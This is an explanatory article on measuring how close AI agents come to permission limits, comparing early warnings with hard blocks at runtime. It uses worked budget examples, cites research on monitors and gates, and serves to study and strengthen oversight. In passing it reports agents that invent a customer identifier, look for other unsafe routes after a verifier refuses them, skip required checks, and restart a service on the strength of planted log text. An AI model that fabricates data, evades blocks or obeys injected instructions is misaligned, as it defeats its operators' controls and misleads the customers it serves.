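# Near-miss detection for AI agents approaching permission boundaries

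## What counts as a near miss at a permission boundary?

Near-miss detection for AI agents measures how close an agent has come to breaking one of its rules, so that a warning can go out before it does. The idea comes from aviation and workplace safety, where people report close calls to learn from them. Most controls on AI agents, by contrast, let every allowed action through and stop a forbidden one when the agent requests it.

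*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses "AI agent" to mean a system that connects a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to ordinary software so that it can call external tools. A tool is a function with a fixed job, such as placing an order, looking up a customer or sending an email. The model picks the tool and fills in the details. The software then carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step.

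A permission boundary is the line between what an agent's permissions allow it to do with its tools and what they do not. The term covers any kind of rule, not only the Amazon Web Services setting of a similar name. Michael and Roesner, who surveyed 21 proposed permission systems, explain that agents make an old problem harder because their behaviour varies from run to run, their range of possible actions is open-ended, and they take in instructions and data mixed together, so a sentence in a retrieved file can act as an order. The established security principle of least privilege is to give a program only the permissions its task needs. Applying it to an agent also leaves less room between ordinary work and the boundary.

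A hypothetical purchasing agent may spend up to $500 a day, with at most $200 on any one order. It may also read up to 1,000 customer records a day and send mail only inside the company. By 14:00 it has spent $410 and read 620 records. It has stayed within its limits, with $90 and 380 records left. But the remaining daily budget is now lower than the cap on single orders, so a $120 order that would have been allowed first thing in the morning would now break the daily limit.

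### The policy check, the violation and the trace

The policy check sits outside the agent and allows or refuses each action before it takes effect. Security engineers call this design a reference monitor, and *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how it works. When the agent issues a tool call t in state s, the monitor suspends the call and computes the state that would result, s′ = Δ(s, t). It then applies a test Π to s′, and the tool runs only if Π returns Allow rather than Block.

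For the purchasing agent at 14:00, s is $410 spent and 620 records read. An order for $120 would bring spending in s′ to $530, so Π returns Block. An order for $85 would bring it to $495, so Π returns Allow, just as it does for a $5 order at 09:00. Π uses the dollar figures, but its output doesn't show how close the agent is to the boundary.

A violation is an action that takes effect even though the permissions forbid it. A policy check should prevent violations, but it can miss them if it doesn't keep track of the relevant state. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example in which a purchasing agent has a cap of $100 per purchase and $250 per day. The agent makes three purchases of $90 in one day. A check that tests each purchase separately allows all three, so the company spends $270 and exceeds the daily cap.

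*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a related case, in which text that an attacker has planted in a log leads an agent to keep restarting a service, which it has permission to do, until nobody can use it. The $270 is a violation because it breaks a written rule that the check failed to apply, whereas the restarts break no rule unless somebody has limited their number. The gap there is in the permissions themselves. Du and colleagues built a monitor that intercepts every tool call and keeps running totals, which helps in both cases once the limits exist.

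The trace lists what the agent did in one run, in order, with the result of each action. Kurady and colleagues include the state after every step, so a trace of the purchasing agent's day would show each order, its price and the total so far. When several agents share a task, the trace must also include the messages in which one agent hands work to another.

### Kinds of boundary

Permissions draw their lines in different ways, and the ways matter because an agent approaches them differently.

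| Kind of boundary | Example | What brings the agent closer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | At most $200 per order | The size of the order |
| Rate | At most 1,000 records a day | Use within the period |
| Expiry time | A refund only within 24 hours of booking | The clock alone |
| Yes/no rule | Mail only inside the company | Nothing gradual |
| Forbidden combination | An agent may read names or account numbers, but not hold both | Each further fact, though the permissions allow it |

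Du and colleagues list rules for many of these boundaries: permitted values (one named email recipient), limits per action, limits on a total, a list of permitted tools, and thresholds on how many calls an agent makes. They do not list expiry times or forbidden combinations.

A daily limit runs down until midnight and then resets, so an agent that has nearly used it up can wait. When a permission has an expiry time, an agent can lose it by waiting. For example, in a set of airline rules that researchers often use to test agents, a customer can cancel with a refund within 24 hours of booking, or at any later time with travel insurance. If the customer is uninsured, an agent that spends too long on other steps can lose permission to cancel the booking with a refund.

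Forbidden combinations are the easiest to overlook, since no single step looks suspicious. Kurady and colleagues describe a loan application in which the income check, the requested amount and the debt-to-income ratio each satisfy their own limit, but the combined risk score is high enough to require referral and no component computes it.

### Three meanings of "near miss"

A near miss is a state or event that comes close to a violation without being one. Writers on AI agents have meant at least three different things by "close".

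The simplest kind of near miss is closeness to a limit. The purchasing agent at 14:00 is $90 from its limit, and it got there by doing its job properly. That $90 is a margin, meaning a measure of how far the present state is from a violation. Amounts, rates and expiry times all have margins like this. So do forbidden combinations, where the margin is the number of facts still missing. A yes/no rule, such as one that depends on whether an address is inside the company, has no margin. Someone has to choose how small a margin must be to count as a near miss, because the threshold can't be derived from the numbers alone.

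*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an action that turned out to be allowed even though the agent skipped a required check. For example, a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a reservation, gives the reservation number and says he booked it this morning. The agent cancels it without looking up the booking time. If the customer told the truth, the cancellation falls within the 24-hour window, and the airline's database is correct only by luck.

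They define a near miss as an action that changes stored data under a rule that depends on some fact, when no earlier tool call in the trace had fetched that fact. Any lookup that returns the fact is enough, but the customer's word doesn't count. How close the case is to the rule's limit doesn't matter, so if the agent never checked a booking's age, the near miss is the same whether the booking was one hour old or 23 hours old.

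One can object that such a case is a violation, not a near miss, because the agent broke the rule to look first. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) lean this way in *PolicyGuide*. They treat an omitted procedural step as a compliance failure in its own right and point out that a later check on the action cannot undo it. The answer depends on how the permission is worded. An agent that skips the check and happens to cancel an eligible booking complies with "Cancel only bookings less than 24 hours old" but violates "look up the booking time, then cancel". Kang and colleagues put the share of procedural requirements at 67.4% in the airline rules, 98.0% in a matching set for telecom and nearly 100% in one for retail, so on a strict reading many skipped checks would count as violations rather than near misses.

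In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study systems in which agents delegate work to one another. They count a run as a near miss when a restriction has weakened or vanished for the agent doing the work, but no unauthorized action has followed. In one of their tasks, the user wants pending supplier payments validated and a batch prepared, with nothing issued before she approves. Suppose the lead agent passes on the job but leaves out the condition, and the worker agent, which has the payment tool, prepares the batch and stops. Every running total can look normal in such a run, even though whether it becomes a violation depends only on which tool the worker calls next.

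The purchasing agent could be in all three situations at once. It has $90 left. Suppose the company also requires it to look up the day's total before each order, and it placed its last order, for $80, without doing so. Suppose it has also asked a second agent to answer a supplier's question about a customer without passing on the rule about mail. Each of these can happen without the others. The remaining budget is recorded in a counter, the missing lookup shows up in the order of calls in the trace, and the missing rule shows up in the text of the handoff, so even a well-tuned spending alert would detect only the low budget.

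### Refused attempts

A refused attempt is a forbidden action that the agent requested and the policy check stopped. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish attempted actions, where the agent has issued the call, from executed actions, where the call has taken effect.

A refused attempt also counts as a near miss in everyday speech and in European law. *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), a cybersecurity law better known as NIS 2, defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but that was "successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise". This definition would seem to cover an email full of customer records that a policy check stopped from leaving the company.

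For early warning, requests blocked by a permission check are better kept separate from cases where the agent stops short of the limit on its own. Under a $500 daily spending limit, an agent that stops at $490 and an agent that requests an order taking its total to $530 both finish the day under the limit, but the second made a forbidden request and only the check held it back. Counting forbidden requests as near misses would also make it circular to test whether near misses predict forbidden requests.

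Refused attempts are also fairly common, and the agent often completes the task anyway. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports the calls that a policy check named FORGE refused in simulated customer service. In the airline setting, FORGE refused 93 calls across 68 of 600 trials, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of those 68. In retail, it refused 153 calls across 131 of 1,368 trials, and the agent completed the task in 108 of those 131. In the largest group of refused calls, 85 across the two settings, the agent tried to act without first retrieving required information or obtaining confirmation.

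That group overlaps with the skipped checks of Rabinovich and colleagues, which shows how much the near-miss label depends on the policy check. In the lucky cancellation, if the check looks up the booking time itself, it finds a recent booking and allows the call, so the result is a near miss. But if the check requires the agent to have already looked it up, it refuses the same call, and the result is a refused attempt. Counts from two systems are therefore hard to compare without knowing what each system's check requires.

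### Finished events and approaches still under way

In older safety fields, a near miss is an event that has already happened. The Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States collects reports of close calls from pilots, flight attendants and others. In 2005 the International Association of Fire Chiefs launched a similar system for firefighters, with voluntary and confidential reports. The Texas Department of Insurance's *Reporting near misses* quotes the federal workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, which defines a near miss as an incident in which nobody was injured and nothing was damaged, but a slight shift in time or position could easily have led to either.

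A near-miss report benefits other people later. Safety+Health's *Implementing a near-miss reporting system* cites a 2013 case study from an alliance between OSHA and the National Safety Council, which attributes near misses generally to a faulty process or management system. Fixing the process may prevent the next accident, but it doesn't change the event that was reported.

The research on skipped checks and lost restrictions follows this older pattern. Rabinovich and colleagues examine completed traces and say they use their method only for evaluation afterwards. Xu and colleagues also have a language model judge whole runs for lost restrictions. By contrast, *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes a monitor that works during the run. At each step, the monitor looks up the estimated probability of a violation within a set number of further steps, and it intervenes if that probability exceeds a threshold.

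At 14:00 the purchasing agent is still approaching its budget limit. It may buy nothing more, in which case the day closes at $410 and a warning at 14:00 would have been a false alarm. Or it may request the $120 order at 15:00. The figures at 14:00 are the same in both cases. Someone who receives a warning then can still do something about the order, but doesn't know whether a violation will follow, as someone reporting a finished near miss would.

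## When does a warning before the limit help more than a block at the limit?

By the time a policy check refuses a request, the agent's earlier actions have already taken effect. Suppose that at 14:00, with $90 of its daily budget left, the purchasing agent is asked to buy a desk in two parts: a top cut to size for $50 and a set of legs for $75. It orders the top, which brings the day's spending to $460. The check then refuses the order for the legs, because it would bring the total to $535, over the $500 limit. The agent has broken no rule, but the company now owns a desk top that has no legs and that the shop won't take back.

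A warning at 14:00 would have come before either order. A manager could have raised the limit by $35, or the agent could have found cheaper legs or held both orders until the budget reset at midnight. Most of these options are still available after the refusal, so the value of the warning depends on how much damage the earlier steps did. If the shop takes returns, the damage is very small. Other half-finished jobs do more damage. For example, an agent that reaches its 1,000-record limit halfway through moving customer accounts between two databases leaves some accounts in each, and programs that look them up may fail until the next day.

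An agent can cause harm using only actions it is permitted to take. The agent that an attacker tricked into repeatedly restarting a service had permission for each restart, so a policy check had no reason to block any of them. A warning about the pace of the restarts could have alerted someone while the service still worked. A badly chosen warning threshold would also do less damage than a badly chosen limit on restarts, because the agent can keep working while a person investigates.

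### How much lead time is enough?

A warning helps only if it comes early enough for a person or a program to respond:

lead time > time to detect the warning + time to decide + time to act

The SafetyDrift monitor gave 3.7 steps of warning. This must be an average, since a single run can't give a fraction of a step, so some warnings came with three steps or fewer to go. Assuming each step takes 10 seconds, the average lead time is 37 seconds. A program could detect the warning in one second, apply a fixed rule in another and suspend the agent's payment tool in five more, leaving 30 seconds to spare. A person who checks a queue of warnings every 15 minutes takes seven and a half minutes on average to see one, and the agent takes 45 more steps in that time. To cover the full 15 minutes, the warning would have to come 90 steps ahead, or each of the 3.7 steps would have to last about four minutes.

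A program can give the person time to respond by pausing the agent as soon as the warning arrives. This works for limits that only the agent's own actions use up, such as spending, but not for an expiry time. A pause is also an early block, so each false alarm can leave the agent idle for 15 minutes.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports measured lead times for ProbGuard, a monitor that forecasts violations. In autonomous driving, ProbGuard warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds ahead at stricter thresholds. A car can brake in that time, and a driver with hands near the wheel can probably take over, but a person working through a queue could not respond in time.

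### What a block does better

A complete policy check applies every rule and tracks everything the rules depend on, so it doesn't need to forecast violations. When a request arrives, it checks the action and the current state against the rules. A $535 request exceeds a $500 limit regardless of why the agent made it, so the answer is the same even if the agent is behaving in a way nobody has seen before or an attacker is steering it. A monitor that learns from past runs can be wrong in either case. A complete check also doesn't require someone to be available to decide how to respond to a 40% chance of a violation.

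For many rules, a refusal also does little harm. If the purchasing agent tries to email a supplier's price list outside the company, the check blocks the email, and the agent still has the draft and can send it to a colleague instead. The earlier steps did no harm, so a warning would have prevented only one refused call, while taking up somebody's attention and possibly adding false alarms. Such cases seem to be common, since agents in the FORGE tests usually completed the task despite a refusal.

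A warning by itself also prevents nothing if nobody responds, so the sensible comparison is between a block alone and a block preceded by a warning.

### Which rules can a block enforce?

There are rules that no amount of blocking can enforce. The standard result comes from Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, who studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He showed that they can enforce a rule only if it is a safety property, meaning roughly that no "bad thing" ever happens. Such a rule must meet three conditions:

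- One can judge each run by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that follows can repair it.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

His example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and moves from the first to the second when the program first reads a file. The second state has no transition for a send, so the monitor terminates the program if it tries to send a message.

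Basin et al. (2012) point out that access control meets the conditions, as do access rules that depend on earlier events. The purchasing agent's daily budget, its mail rule and a ban on holding names together with account numbers are all rules of these kinds. A rule against leaking information does not qualify in general, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a single run doesn't show that. A promise that nobody will be denied a resource forever doesn't qualify either, because any delay so far might still end.

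Adding a deadline turns such a promise into a safety property, for example that nobody waits longer than a fixed number of seconds. A monitor can then detect when the property is violated, but it may still be unable to prevent the violation. Schneider notes that some safety properties have no enforcement mechanism, and Basin et al. refined his account by separating the actions a monitor can stop from those it can only observe. A monitor can only observe the passing of time. If the purchasing agent must confirm each order within 48 hours, stopping the agent does nothing to confirm yesterday's order, but a reminder at hour 42 might. Such deadlines are the clearest case for a warning, because there is no request to refuse.

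Schneider also shows the drawback of blocking early to get the benefit of a warning. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but it stops runs that would not have broken the original rule. A hard limit of $400 instead of $500 would have stopped the purchasing agent before it reached $410, although all its orders up to that point were within its permissions.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this theory to agents that use tools. His gate is a policy check that can also replace the requested call with another, but it can't undo a call that has run. He requires the gate to be sound, so that no violation takes effect whatever the agent proposes, and transparent, so that it never alters a run that complies. He proves that a gate can be both for exactly those safety properties whose permitted histories its memory can recognise, where the memory consists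 of a fixed set of states, some stored values and counters.

A daily cap on transfers to each recipient passes this test. The gate keeps one counter for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer of v only if the amount already sent plus v is at most the cap c. A rule that the agent sends nothing after the user revokes access also passes. A rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation fails. If the gate allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and the money has already been sent. Blocking the payment could stop a run that might have complied. Older theory handled this with monitors that hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but that doesn't work when the payment has to go out first.

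Ray's proof also assumes that the gate can correctly determine every fact the rule depends on. A block is therefore exact only where a program can compute the rule exactly, as when it adds up dollars. Deciding whether an email contains personal information takes judgement, and if another language model makes that judgement, the gate must again trade missed violations against false blocks. Ray measured this trade-off with 23 models on 132 short instructions, 35 of them attacks. When he set the threshold of one model, Gemma-2-9B, to hold missed attacks to 10%, it wrongly blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions. With a 5% target, every model's threshold blocked everything, but this is little evidence about the models, because half the sample, about 18 attacks, is too few for his method to certify a 5% miss rate however good the model is. The instructions were also presented without the surrounding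 tool calls, so a gate with more context may do better.

### What agents do after a refusal

A block can also fail if the agent responds to it badly. Dantas and colleagues call one version of this the "verifier tax" and regard it as the most consequential finding from any single study they surveyed. In the tests they cite, a verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agent completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and within the rules. They attribute the gap to the agent searching for another unsafe route when the verifier blocks the first.

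The figures come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in simulated airline and retail customer service. The paper uses the term simply for the extra computation that checking requires. The version with a verifier needed 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text, though an added planning stage accounted for part of the increase. The verifier was the same language model with a different prompt and a copy of the rules. It could reject a proposal up to three times in a turn, after which the last proposal went through.

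Sah and colleagues also ran the agents with no verifier at all, and the comparison weakens the survey's reading considerably.

| Model and setting | Correct and compliant, no verifier | Correct and compliant, with verifier | Correct overall, no verifier | Correct overall, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
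| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

Compliant success was about as low without blocking, and in one setting it rose with the verifier. The study shows that blocking failed to produce safe completions, not that it reduced them. The most frequent violation, inventing a customer identifier, also happened when there was no block to evade. In one run with no verifier, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it. A program could catch this by checking whether each identifier appeared in an earlier lookup, as Sah and colleagues recommend. Their results therefore concern a fallible verifier and do not show how agents would perform under a complete policy check.

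The study offers only weak evidence that refusals keep agents from finishing tasks. Agents succeeded in 18.7% of runs where the verifier rejected something but no tool returned an error, compared with 21.3% of runs with neither problem. When both occurred, success fell to 7.7%. Better recovery tools may matter more than fewer blocks. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, a system that makes the model generate a compliant call instead of the forbidden one. With GPT-5, it raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. They give their lowest certainty rating to both the Agent-C evidence and the verifier tax.

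The general idea that a block changes what an agent does next has firmer support. Ray proves that two agents can behave identically when nothing blocks them but differ after a block, when one moves on to a harmless step and the other proposes a new violation. You can't tell the two apart from records of runs without a gate. Ray then ran 389 test tasks containing planted attacks, once with a gate and once without. With a strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only in the ungated run and 5 only in the gated run. With a lighter gate, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to the gate's effect on the agent, which assumes that the agent wouldn't have varied that much between runs anyway.

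His theory turns this into a rule for when to block. Let p be the probability that a call is a violation, λ the cost assigned to a violation and w the cost of blocking an innocent call. Let Γ be how much more the rest of the run is expected to cost after a block than after letting the call through. The gate should block when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

With λ = 1,000 and w = 50, the left side at p = 0.2 is 200 − 40 = 160. The gate should therefore block the call if the agent accepts refusals and Γ is zero, but let it through if the agent tends to improvise after a refusal and Γ is 300. At p = 0.9 the left side is 895, so the gate should block the call in both cases.

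Dantas and colleagues reach a similar position without the formula. They propose early warnings in general and hard blocks for violations that are both highly certain and severe. They argue that a warning lets a person step in without pushing the agent towards other unsafe routes. Their main evidence is again ProbGuard, which cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% in tests with household agents while the agents still completed 80.4% of tasks. Other safeguards would need to stop the remaining third or so of unsafe behaviour, and none of the studies they surveyed compared this approach with hard blocking on the same tasks.

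The proposal suits rules that depend on judgement, where a block may be wrong. It is harder to defend for rules that a program can compute. If the limit is $500, an order that takes spending to $535 is certainly a violation, though not a severe one, and a check that only warned about it would make the limit advisory. For these rules, the system should warn the agent as it approaches the limit and still block any order that exceeds it.

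### Drift towards the boundary

Another argument for warnings applies to months of work rather than a single run. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that major industrial accidents seldom come from a coincidence of independent failures. He described work as moving within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the boundary of acceptable performance, beyond which accidents happen. Managers demand efficiency to avoid economic failure, and workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the boundary of acceptable performance, while safety campaigns push it back. People try small variations all the time, and the ones that save money or effort tend to stay.

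Rasmussen's main case is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Different people had added equipment to the ship, loaded it with overweight trucks and too many passengers, moved it to a harbour with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure. Each was saving money or time in one part of the operation, and none could see how far the others had reduced the safety margin. After that, a single act was enough to set off the accident. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen concludes that managers who must keep adapting and cutting costs need visible indicators of where safe conditions end.

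Rasmussen was writing about people and companies, but people also decide how much work an agent gets. Suppose the purchasing agent spends around $300 on most days in its first month. Because it causes no trouble, its managers give it more to buy, and by the fourth month it regularly spends $480 a day. A log of refusals would be empty throughout, but a chart of the daily totals would show the trend in the second month, early enough even for someone who checks it once a week.

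His argument is weaker where a complete policy check covers the boundary, since the check will stop an agent that reaches $500, whereas the ferry's operators had no such check. It is stronger where several components each enforce their own limit and nobody checks the combined result, as with the loan application that passed every separate check. Making the boundary visible can also speed up the drift toward it, because a manager who sees $90 unspent every evening may well give the agent another $90 of work.

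## How is the distance to a single limit measured?

At 14:00 the purchasing agent can still spend $90 and read 380 customer records. Dollars and records don't compare directly, so the simplest measure, headroom, expresses what is left as a share of the limit:

headroom = (limit − use) / limit

For money this gives (500 − 410) / 500 = 18%, and for records (1,000 − 620) / 1,000 = 38%. By this measure the agent is closer to its spending limit. A monitor needs only a counter and the limit to compute headroom, and a manager can understand it at a glance. But 18% at 14:00 is worrying if the agent is spending fast and harmless if it has finished buying for the day.

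### Time to limit

Suppose that over the past three hours the agent spent $90 and read 570 records, which comes to $30 and 190 records an hour. Dividing what is left by the rate of use gives the time to limit:

time to limit = (limit − use) / rate of use

At the present pace, the money will last 90 / 30 = 3 hours, until 17:00, and the records will last 380 / 190 = 2 hours, until 16:00. The agent will run out of records first, even though the spending limit was closer when measured by headroom. Time to limit also shows when a limit can be ignored. An agent spending $5 an hour would need 18 hours to use up $90, but its budget resets in 10.

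Traffic researchers have used a similar measure for decades. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed grading near misses between vehicles by their time-to-collision, which is the gap between the vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 30 metres behind one travelling at 15, the gap closes at 5 metres per second and the cars will collide in six seconds. When the car behind is no faster than the one in front, the formula in *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022) sets the time to infinity. Similarly, an agent that has stopped buying has an infinite time to limit, even with one dollar left.

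Time-to-collision assumes that both vehicles keep their speed and direction. *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics* (2023) lists later variants, including one that allows for acceleration and one that adds up how long a vehicle's time-to-collision stays below a chosen threshold. Allowing for acceleration would matter for an agent that keeps starting more searches in parallel, because it would run out of records sooner than it would at its present rate.

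Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, recount that Swedish researchers studying an urban intersection at first called an encounter serious if less than 1.5 seconds remained when a driver began to brake or swerve. At rural intersections they found that they also had to consider speed, so they ended up dividing the time by the closing speed. This ratio reflects how hard a driver must brake to stop in time. Unlike a moving car, an agent stops spending when somebody suspends its payment tool, except on orders already under way. An agent that places 20 orders at once therefore needs an earlier warning than an agent that places them one at a time, even if both have three hours left.

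The weakness of time to limit is that it depends on the period used to measure the spending rate. An agent buys in separate orders, so its spending rises in jumps. Suppose the $90 consisted of a $10 order at 11:30 and an $80 order at 13:30. Measured over the past three hours, the rate is $30 an hour, and the remaining money would last three hours. Over the past hour, the rate is $80 an hour, and the money would last just over an hour. Over the past 15 minutes, the rate is zero, so the estimated time to limit is infinite.

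Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, describes the same problem with failed requests. In its example, a service receives 10 requests an hour and must answer 99.9% of them correctly, so only seven may fail in 30 days. A single failure uses 13.9% of the month's allowance, and if failures continued at one an hour, the allowance would last about seven hours. But the failure may have had a temporary cause that nobody needs to investigate. Google's suggestions include pooling several small services and measuring over a longer period. For an agent, a longer period gives a steadier rate, but the estimate takes longer to change when the agent does speed up.

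Some limits are also reached too quickly to measure the approach. Google calculates that a service with a monthly target of 99.999% would use its whole allowance in 26 seconds of complete failure, less than the interval at which many monitoring systems collect data. An agent that reads 50 records a second would use its remaining 380 in under eight seconds, and a monitor that updates once a minute would probably miss the approach.

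### The largest permitted step

Headroom and time to limit both treat use as a steady flow. A more cautious measure asks what the largest single action could do:

worst-case one-step margin = (limit − use) − largest permitted step

The company allows orders of up to $200, so the agent's margin is $90 − $200 = −$110. A negative margin means that one order of a permitted size could cross the daily limit. A complete policy check would refuse that order, so the negative margin here indicates a risk of refusal, not of overspending. If each query returns at most 50 records, the margin for records is 380 − 50 = 330. Seven full queries fit within the limit, and the eighth could cross it.

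The spending margin had been negative since the total passed $300, when headroom was still 40%. In general, one step can cross a limit as soon as headroom falls below the largest step divided by the limit, here 200 / 500. This agent would not reach a warning set at 20% headroom until $400, after $100 of spending during which any single order could have crossed the limit.

The measure is often too pessimistic. If most orders cost less than $80, the agent will usually place at least one more order without crossing the limit after the margin turns negative. If the company allowed single orders of $500, the margin would be zero at midnight and negative after the first purchase, so it would give no useful warning. The calculation could replace the largest permitted order with an amount that few past orders exceeded, but then an unusually large order could cross the limit without warning.

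Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets, mostly on calls to the language models that run them. In one, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Khan selected projects partly because they had such reports, so the collection shows that overruns recur but can't be used to estimate how often. He points out that budget alerts in existing software typically come after the agent has paid for the call.

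His own program deliberately overestimates each call's cost, reserves that amount beforehand and refuses the call if the reservation would exceed the cap. In 160 live tests, it never exceeded the cap or wrongly refused a call. It stayed under the cap by reserving far too much, on average 6.2 times the actual cost (median 2.5). Measuring the text with the model provider's own method reduced the reservation to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the actual cost, but added roughly one to two seconds to each call.

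The approach also needs an upper bound on the step, and sometimes there isn't one. Khan notes that the usual cap on output length does not limit the hidden text that reasoning models produce before they answer, which providers charge for. For these models he recommends the provider's own controls as the main safeguard.

When several actions can run at the same time, every measure of distance should account for reservations, the amounts set aside for actions that haven't finished. Suppose the purchasing agent hands some of its work to a second agent. Both see $90 left, and each places a $60 order. Khan tested a similar case, in which agents working in parallel drew on one budget. A plain counter let them overspend in all 30 runs, and a counter that made each agent wait its turn prevented it in all 30. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes software for running agents under resource limits. The software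 reserves the maximum an action could use before the action starts and replaces it with the actual amount afterwards. If the outcome is unclear and no better figure exists, it charges the maximum. With one $60 order pending, the purchasing agent's remaining budget would be $30, so its headroom would be 6% rather than 18%.

### Robustness in temporal logic

Headroom suits a counter that only goes up. For rules about values that rise and fall, or about deadlines, engineers often use signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the temperature always stays below 80 degrees" or "the pressure drops within five seconds". An ordinary logic only determines whether such a statement is true, so it gives the same result for a value just under a limit as for one far under it, as Donzé and Maler (2010) point out in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*.

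In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) replace the yes-or-no answer about whether a signal complies with a number they call robustness. This is roughly the largest disturbance a recorded signal can undergo before the answer changes. In their example, a signal that falls below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals comply, but one barely does, and a little random noise makes it fail.

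In Donzé and Maler's version, a monitor computes the number from the inside of the rule outwards:

- A comparison of the form f(x) ≥ 0 has the value f(x).
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values.
- "Always" takes the smallest value over the period.
- "At some point in the period" takes the largest.

The rule "spending always stays at or below $500" becomes "always 500 − spending ≥ 0", so its robustness ρ is

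ρ = min over the trace of (500 − spending)

The agent's total was $320 at 11:00, $330 after the first of its two later orders and $410 after the second. Subtracting these totals from the $500 limit gives $180, $170 and $90, of which the smallest is $90. A positive result means that the agent has kept to the rule, and a negative result means that it has broken it. Donzé and Maler count zero as compliance, which matches a limit that allows exactly $500.

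For a running total, robustness is the money left. Fainekos and Pappas prove that any signal that always stays closer to the recorded signal than the recorded signal's robustness also satisfies the rule. With $90 left, the agent is therefore still within its limit if the counter has missed less than $90 in delivery charges. Since the total can only rise, the day's robustness can finish at no more than $90.

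Robustness can be smaller than the present distance to the limit when a value can recover. Suppose the agent pays from a prepaid card that must always hold at least $100. The balance falls from $400 to $130, and then somebody tops it up to $350. The agent now has $250 to spare, but the robustness of the whole trace is $30 because the balance was once only $30 above the limit. A live warning should use the $250, while a report on close calls should use the $30. Hayward similarly measured how near vehicles had come to a crash by the lowest time-to-collision in the encounter.

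Deadlines need a different measure. Donzé and Maler show three signals that reach the same peak within a required period and so have the same robustness, although one of them almost misses the deadline. They therefore define time robustness, which measures how much earlier or later events could happen without changing whether the requirement is met. If the purchasing agent must confirm an order within 48 hours, the time robustness is six hours when it confirms at hour 42 and one hour when it confirms at hour 47.

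### Control barrier functions

The measures so far describe where the agent is. Control engineers, who design the software that steers robots and vehicles, also limit how quickly a system may approach a boundary. They choose a function h that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative outside, which for the spending limit can simply be 500 − spending. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the condition for systems that move in separate steps:

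h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

Each step may use at most a fraction γ of the remaining distance. With h = 90 and γ = 0.3, h must be at least 63 after the next step, so the agent may spend at most $27. If it spends the full $27, it may spend up to $18.90 on the following order and, if it spends all of that, up to $13.23 on the one after. After ten orders of the maximum size, $2.54 would remain. A smaller γ makes the agent approach the limit more slowly.

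The condition guarantees that the agent never crosses the limit. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves this by showing that if h starts at or above zero and each value is at least a fixed positive fraction of the one before, no value can be negative. With γ = 1, the condition reduces to h(next) ≥ 0, which is what an ordinary policy check tests, so an ordinary check is the least cautious version of the condition.

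The condition would work poorly as a hard rule for purchasing, because an order can't be scaled down the way a car's speed can. An agent that needs a $60 part can't buy $27 worth of it. Even in the morning, with the full $500 available, γ = 0.3 allows only $150, so the rule would block a $200 order that the company permits and that would leave $300. A monitor can instead use the same formula as a warning, sending an alert when a request would use more than a share γ of the remaining distance. At 14:00, an $85 order passes the policy check but triggers an alert because it would use 94% of what is left. Three $20 orders in a row would use 22%, 29% and 40% of what is left before each one, so only the third would trigger an alert.

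The condition also leaves room for mistakes about the next state, which a monitor has to predict before the action runs. An order quoted at $27 might come with a $15 delivery fee. h would then fall to 48, which breaks the condition but keeps the agent well within its budget. If γ were 1, the condition would allow a $90 order, and the same fee would put the agent over the limit. For more complicated systems, programs learn the barrier function from data. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* that a learned function's guarantee may not hold when conditions differ from those in training. The spending limit avoids this problem because its h is plain subtraction.

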